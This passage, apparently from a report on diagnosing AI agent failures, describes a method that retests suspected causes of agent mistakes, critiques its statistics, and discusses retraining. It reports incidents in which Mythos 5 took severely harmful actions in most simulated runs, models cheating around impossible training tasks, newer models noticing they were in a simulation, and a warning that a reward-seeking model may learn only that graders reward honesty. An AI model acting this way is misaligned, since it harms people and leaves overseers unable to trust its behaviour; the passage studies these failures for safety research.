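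Newer methods test a proposed cause instead of only reading the record. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failed run, such as one where an agent calculates a total but never saves the report. A language model proposes an explanation and builds at least three new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, perhaps replacing a spreadsheet with a database. The method attributes the mistake to the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, and to the original task if it never recurs.

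Across 22 combinations of models and supporting software, the method collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of recurring mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These figures are not comparable with those from 2025. The reviewers' judgments show that the descriptions fit the failures, but not that the method finds the decisive step or that correcting the mistake would have led to success.

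The label "agent behaviour" is also easier to earn than it sounds. The search allows three runs of each new task and counts a mistake as recurring if it appears in any of them. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 30% of its runs, independently each time. The chance that the mistake appears in a given task is

$$1-0.7^3\approx 0.66,$$

and the chance that it appears in at least two of three tasks is about 73%. The label can therefore apply to a mistake that the agent usually avoids.

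Recurrence also does not show which part is at fault. An agent that never saves its report may believe that the software saves it automatically, may not treat a saved file as part of the job, or may keep running out of steps. Any of these problems would recur in new tasks. To tell them apart, an engineer could use separate runs to tell the agent that nothing saves automatically, state that the job includes a saved file, and allow more steps.

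### Retraining, better information and responsibility

If an agent would give up a false belief on learning the truth, the right repair is better information. The research model and Opus 4.7 responded to clear facts, so accurate instructions and visible notices about permission would probably have prevented much of the harm. The information has to reach the agent when it acts, because Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder from only three turns earlier.

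An agent that explains away the truth needs retraining. Anthropic tried this with tasks it had deliberately made impossible, rewarding the model only when it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version of Mythos 5 partway through training averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these tasks reduced the average to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers the omission a mistake.

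In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

Retraining may also change an agent's beliefs without changing its aim. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks reward could learn from safety training only that graders now reward honesty. It would then behave well until it came to believe otherwise. Repeating their experiment after the training would help reveal this. A wrong aim counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the training reward was correct. Anthropic found flawed training tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable, and it suspects that rewarding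 cheating during training contributes to this kind of behaviour.

These diagnoses don't determine who is responsible. People told the Claude models that they had no internet access when they did, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared system that let them communicate. Those failures would have needed correcting even if the agents' aims had been faultless. Anthropic calls the configuration error the immediate cause of its incidents but still holds that its models should behave well when other safeguards fail.

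The organisation that trained an agent is usually the only one able to rerun it with different facts, so it has great influence over the diagnosis. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents with wide access to records and staff. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.
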